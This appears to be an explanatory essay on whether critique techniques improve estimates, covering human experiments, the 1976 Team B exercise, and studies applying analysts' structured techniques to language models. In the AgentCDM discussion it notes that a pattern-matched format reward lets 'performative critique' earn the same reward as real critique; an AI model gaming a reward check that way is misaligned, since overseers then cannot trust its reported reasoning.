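Deciding whether a first estimate was too high or too low may make judgement worse. Gaertig and Simmons (2021), in *The Psychology of Second Guesses*, tested this step in nine experiments with 8,465 people. In most of the experiments, people estimated things like the percentage of survey participants who preferred politics to sports. Everyone made a second guess, but some had to say beforehand whether the true figure was higher or lower than their first guess.

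In the first five experiments, the average of the two guesses beat the first guess 47% to 55% of the time without this question and 46% to 50% of the time with it. The question made people more likely to place their second guess further from the middle of the scale than their first. About three quarters of first guesses were already too far from the middle, so this often made the second guess worse. The question helped when the correct answer was extreme.

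People can also get a different estimate by imagining the answer of someone they often disagree with. Van de Calseyde and Efendić (2022), in *Taking a Disagreeing Perspective Improves the Accuracy of People’s Quantitative Estimates*, reported that this improved accuracy in five experiments with 6,425 people. A commentary, *Drawing Generalizable Conclusions From Multilevel Models*, argued that the benefit was an illusion, because the original analysis hadn't allowed for the effect to vary from question to question.

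Three further experiments with 2,884 people may reconcile these results. *Disagreeing Perspectives Enhance Inner-Crowd Wisdom for Difficult (but Not Easy) Questions* reports that taking a disagreeing perspective improves accuracy on difficult questions and reduces it on easier ones. The arithmetic of averaging suggests why. If the first guess is 30 years out, the second can fall anywhere in a 120-year range and make the average more accurate than the first guess. If the first guess is five years out, that range is only 20 years, and a deliberately different guess can easily fall outside it.

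### Team B and the Soviet threat

The best-known exercise with competing teams probably made the overall picture of Soviet forces less accurate. In 1976, CIA director George H. W. Bush let outside experts challenge the official estimates of Soviet nuclear strength. Members of a presidential advisory board had pressed for this because they thought the estimates were too optimistic. The outsiders formed three teams and had access to the same secret information as the government's analysts. Two teams studied missile accuracy and air defence. The third, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, studied Soviet strategic aims and is usually the one people mean by "Team B".

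The organisers picked members for Pipes's team who were known to think the Soviet threat was more serious than officially estimated. Unlike devil's advocates, they sincerely disagreed with the government's analysts.

Team B concluded that the Soviet Union was seeking military superiority and preparing to fight and win a nuclear war. Some of its specific judgements were badly wrong. It suggested that the Soviets might have 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but they had about 235. It also found no evidence that they had deployed a way of detecting submarines without sound, yet suggested they might already have done so. Missing evidence can be consistent with a secret programme, as Heuer's example of India's nuclear tests shows, but it is also consistent with no programme.

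Team B's pessimism probably pushed in the wrong direction. In 1989, an internal CIA review found that the official estimates from 1974 to 1986 had exaggerated how fast the Soviets would modernise their nuclear forces. In the example with dates, this is like averaging guesses of 1830 and 1840 when the answer is 1800. A team that thought the official estimates were too alarming might have helped cancel the error, but the organisers didn't appoint one. In 1978, a Senate committee criticised Team B for representing only one segment of opinion.

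In a 1986 article defending the exercise, Pipes argued that the team's job was to interpret Soviet intentions, not to count weapons, and that the CIA had wrongly assumed that Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war as Americans did. This criticism had some merit, because Soviet military writers discussed how to fight and win such a war. The team's mistakes about bombers don't show that it was wrong about Soviet doctrine.

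The organisers also had some reason to look for pessimists, because official estimates in the 1960s had repeatedly underpredicted the growth of the Soviet missile force. A more pessimistic team might have corrected a lasting bias, but the organisers couldn't tell from those earlier mistakes which way the estimates were wrong in 1976.

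## Do analysts' techniques work when given to language models?

Analysts' techniques sometimes make language models more accurate, but the evidence is limited. Prompts based on the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) have helped models with multiple-choice questions and murder mysteries. Similar prompts have barely improved forecasts of real events, which are closer to an intelligence analyst's work. No published test appears to compare an ACH prompt with an equally long prompt containing no criticism, so some of the gains may come from the model writing more before it answers.

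### ACH on questions with known answers

Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *AgentCDM*, had several copies of a model answer each question separately, then had another copy read their answers and choose a final one. With a plain prompt, this last copy just gave its judgement. With the ACH prompt, it followed a version of Heuer's procedure in which it also had to check its ratings for bias and try to refute its own choice.

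These are average scores over three multiple-choice tests:

| Model | One answer (% right) | Vote | Plain prompt | ACH prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 51.7 | 51.3 | 47.9 | 53.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 61.5 | 61.6 | 59.5 | 62.7 |
| GLM-4 9B | 66.3 | 66.7 | 69.2 | 70.8 |
| Qwen2 72B | 68.2 | 67.5 | 69.6 | 72.8 |
| GPT-4 | 81.7 | 82.4 | 82.8 | 80.0 |

ACH was the best method for the four weaker models and the worst for GPT-4. Most of GPT-4's loss came from MMLU-Pro, the hardest test, where it scored 71.2% with the plain prompt and 64.2% with ACH. The vote was also an unusually weak baseline, since it barely improved on a single answer here but added about 5 and 10 points in Choi and colleagues' tests.

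Zhao and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model to make the final choice. In the first stage, they rewarded it for correct answers and for reasoning that followed the ACH format, which a program checked by matching patterns in the text. After this stage alone, the model scored 49.4% on MMLU-Pro, below the 52.5% it got with an ordinary prompt. A format check doesn't measure whether the matrix affected the answer, so performative critique earns the same format reward as real critique.

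A second stage relaxed the format requirement, and the MMLU-Pro score rose to 65.2%. But that model had trained on MMLU-Pro questions, and versions trained in both stages on the other two tests' questions scored only 55.0% and 52.0% on MMLU-Pro. Much of the gain therefore seems to have come from practising on similar questions.

Lee, Kang and Shin report more consistent gains in *Make LLMs See Like Investigators, Not Just Think More* (2026). They applied criminal investigators' techniques to written murder mysteries, and all ten models they tested identified the culprit more often than with general-purpose prompting methods. Organising the case around hypotheses produced 89% of the improvement that remained after filtering out irrelevant information. This is the best evidence so far that the structure itself can help, though murder mysteries have a fixed list of suspects and clues planted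 by an author.

### Techniques for finding hypotheses

Analysts also use structured analytic techniques (SATs) to think of explanations they might have missed. *Before the Action* (Zhong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these techniques help language models do the same, using 15 models and 988 cases, such as accidents and server failures. The experts' conclusions had been removed from the cases. Each model proposed hypotheses worth investigating, with and without first working through techniques chosen from a set of 12, including ACH. Another model then compared the proposals in pairs, and these comparisons determined each model's rating with and without the techniques.

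The techniques raised nine models' ratings and lowered six, and the average change was almost exactly zero. Kimi K2.5 gained 88 points and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 58. About 340 points separated the best result from the worst.

The results depended on the field. With the techniques, 10 to 12 of the 15 models did better in finance, IT failures and accident investigation, while 10 to 13 did worse in biomedicine, machine learning and social science. The techniques may suit investigations better. Another possible explanation is that the scientific cases called for a single hypothesis, so a model that had worked out several would have had to discard most of them. Zhong and colleagues found transcripts in which a model developed several plausible explanations and then left some out of its answer.

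These ratings measure which proposals the judge preferred, not which hypotheses were true. The judge's overall ranking of the models closely matched human experts', but the judge and the experts could both favour an analysis because it looks thorough.

### Looking for evidence against a guess

A "consider the opposite" instruction can help a model choose what to test. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapted a 1960 experiment by the psychologist Peter Wason. Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a hidden rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three. The rule was any three increasing numbers. Someone who guesses "even numbers" and tests only even numbers may never find out that the guess is wrong.

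The models had 45 turns at similar puzzles. On each turn they guessed the rule and proposed three numbers, and a program reported whether the numbers fitted it. One prompt was to make each new set of numbers the opposite of the last in some respect. Another was to look for two rules, one for sets that fit and one for sets that don't.

| Models | Plain prompt (% of rules found) | Opposites | Two rules |
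|---|---|---|---|
| Six with reasoning | 42 | 55 | 57 |
| Five without reasoning | 19 | 25 | 13 |

The paper's headline improvement, from 42% to 56%, therefore applies only to the models with reasoning. Most of them wrote more with the new prompts, but extra text can't explain every gain, since QwQ 32B wrote 17% less per turn with the opposites prompt and found 59% of the rules, up from 50%.

The program answered every test, so the prompts helped models gather outside feedback rather than find errors by rereading. The scoring was also generous because a model succeeded if any of its guesses was right, even if it later gave a different answer.

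### Forecasts of real events

Forecasting is a good test of analysts' techniques because forecasts can be checked against what happened. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) gave four models 100 questions about events in December 2024, after the models' training data ended. They compared a plain request for a probability with 37 variations of that request.

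The models' Brier scores averaged between 0.21 and 0.23. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. Answering 50% every time scores 0.25.

| Addition to the plain prompt | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|
| Ask how often the event would occur in 100 similar cases | −0.014 |
| Start from the base rate | −0.011 |
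| List pros and cons | −0.009 |
| Premortem (imagine each outcome has happened and explain why) | −0.008 |
| Self-critique | −0.004 |
| Simulated debate | −0.003 |
| Guard against anchoring | +0.001 |
| Bayesian reasoning | +0.030 |
| Propose, evaluate and select | +0.033 |

In the main analysis, only the last two prompts produced results that differed reliably from those of the plain prompt. Both made the forecasts less accurate and more confident, moving them further from 50%. In a simpler analysis, the two prompts about base rates produced small but reliable gains. Heuer's version of ACH has no step for base rates.

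Schoenegger and colleagues then tried longer combinations of prompts and added two reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini, but no combination reliably improved the forecasts. In *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Self-Improve*, Kacholia had nine models analyse their past forecasts and rewrite their own prompts. This didn't improve their forecasting either.

The first experiment rules out large benefits on its questions, but not small ones. The premortem result, for example, is compatible with an improvement of up to about 0.019. The models had no news to read, and some questions were close to coin flips, such as whether a French weather station would be warmer a week later. Criticism can't improve a forecast much when the model has so little information. It might help more if the model had a file of conflicting reports.

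### Demonstrations without accuracy scores

Several people have built tools that run SATs with language models, but these mostly show that a model can complete the steps. In *LLM SATs FTW*, Roberts (2025) demonstrated an ACH program by asking who was behind the XZ backdoor, malicious code hidden in a widely used compression tool. The program's conclusion can't be checked because no answer has been publicly established.

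Roberts also had a model list the key assumptions in a report about North Korean IT workers' involvement in cybercrime. One assumption it listed was that these workers are involved in cybercrime, which is what the report set out to show. The model had relabelled the report's claim as an assumption instead of finding an unstated premise.

*GroundWork* (2026) describes a tool that arranges evidence in a matrix against competing claims. In its intelligence example, an analyst compares two opposing five-year judgements about dependence on China for magnets, and the evidence in the matrix appears to favour neither. That could be a useful warning, but the example doesn't test whether analysts with the tool reach better conclusions.

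Aperstein, Remez and Apartsin are working on a proper forecasting test of ACH. In *Evidence Matrix Reasoning*, they plan to compare an ACH matrix with majority voting, debate and other methods on questions with known outcomes. Their draft already includes a passage explaining the method's gains, but it has no main results yet.

### Where the comparison with analysts holds

Both analysts and models can complete a procedure without basing their conclusion on it. In the experiment with the four tribes, some analysts reached conclusions that didn't match their own matrices. Similarly, Zhong and colleagues' models dropped explanations they had just developed.

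A reviewer may also share the author's errors. Analysts in one agency read the same reports and learn the same assumptions, so a colleague who fills in a second matrix may repeat the mistakes in the first. A second copy of a model can likewise repeat the first copy's mistakes.

Another risk with both analysts and models is that readers mistake a tidy record for a correct one. A completed matrix looks the same whether the ratings are good or bad. The risk may be greater with models, because they can fill in a matrix in seconds, while an analyst who has spent days on one has at least read the evidence.

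### Where the comparison breaks down

Unlike an analyst, who can't forget a conclusion before reviewing it, a model can be run in a new conversation that doesn't include its draft. This removes the draft's influence, but any errors the model learned in training remain.

Repeating the work is also much easier with a model. Mandel and colleagues needed 50 analysts for their largest average, while a program can request 50 answers from a model in minutes. But the analysts' judgements are probably more independent, so averaging 50 answers from one model would probably improve accuracy less than averaging answers from 50 people.

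Developers can also train a model on the accuracy of its critiques, as DeepSeek did with mathematical proofs. Analysts rarely get such clear feedback, partly because many of their questions take years to resolve. But a model would lose this advantage on intelligence questions, because its answers would be as hard to score as a person's.

The disappointing results with analysts are a reason to test SAT prompts before trusting them, but they don't show that the prompts will fail. The standard is also higher for a model, because it can easily be run several times on the same question. An agency may find a technique worthwhile if it beats one analyst's unaided judgement, but a prompt has to beat several fresh attempts by the model.

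### Do models have human biases for human reasons?

A remedy designed for people may not work on a model, because the model can show the same bias for a different reason. Psychologists have suggested that a number anchors people's estimates because they adjust too little from it, or because it brings to mind facts that fit it. A model's estimate can shift simply because the number is in the text from which it predicts the next words.

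*Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) finds that the influence of anchors tends to be shallow in models' internal processing, and that anchors affect reasoning models only mildly. This doesn't establish whether the cause resembles any of the causes of anchoring in people.

One remedy that *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) tested was telling the model to ignore an expert's answer included in the prompt. Such an instruction may be the best option for a person who has already seen the answer, but someone using a model can delete the answer from the prompt and ask again.

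A model's score on a test of human bias, such as confirmation bias, is a poor substitute for measuring its accuracy. Among the models Jhaveri and colleagues studied, those that more often tested numbers that didn't fit their guess also tended to find more rules, as in Wason's study. But when the researchers switched on reasoning in three Qwen3 models, the models ran a smaller share of such tests and still found more rules, so reasoning evidently helped in some other way.

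### An experiment that would settle much of this

Researchers could take questions that resolved after a model's training data ended, supply the same news articles each time, and compare four methods:

- **Plain answer.** The model reads the articles and answers.
- **SAT prompt.** It works through ACH or another technique before answering.
- **Equal-length prompt.** It does the same amount of writing without any criticism, for example by summarising each article and restating the question.
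- **Majority vote.** It gives plain answers in separate conversations until they have cost as much as the SAT prompt, and the most common answer wins. If the answers are probabilities, the researchers average them.

If the SAT prompt beats the plain answer but not the equal-length prompt, the gain came from the extra writing rather than the criticism. If it beats the equal-length prompt but loses to the vote, the criticism helps somewhat, but using the same computation for more attempts helps more. Only a win over the vote would show that the technique is a good use of the computation.

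Aperstein and colleagues estimate that a single answer with retrieved articles costs about twice as much as a direct answer, and the basic version of their ACH method about 20 times as much. A fair comparison at equal cost would therefore be a vote among about ten answers with articles.

The experiment would need many more than 100 questions. Judging by how much individual forecasts varied in Schoenegger and colleagues' study, an 80% chance of detecting a 0.01 improvement in the Brier score would require about 900 questions for a premortem and about 1,600 for self-critique. Aperstein and colleagues have already collected about 1,170 suitable questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites.

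About 83% of those questions turned out as the forecasting crowd expected, so a model could score well by always agreeing with the crowd. Aperstein and colleagues plan to focus on the surprises, but a model that always predicted a surprise would get all of those right, so they should report results for both groups. They should also test weak and strong models separately, because ACH helped the weaker models in Zhao and colleagues' study but hurt GPT-4.
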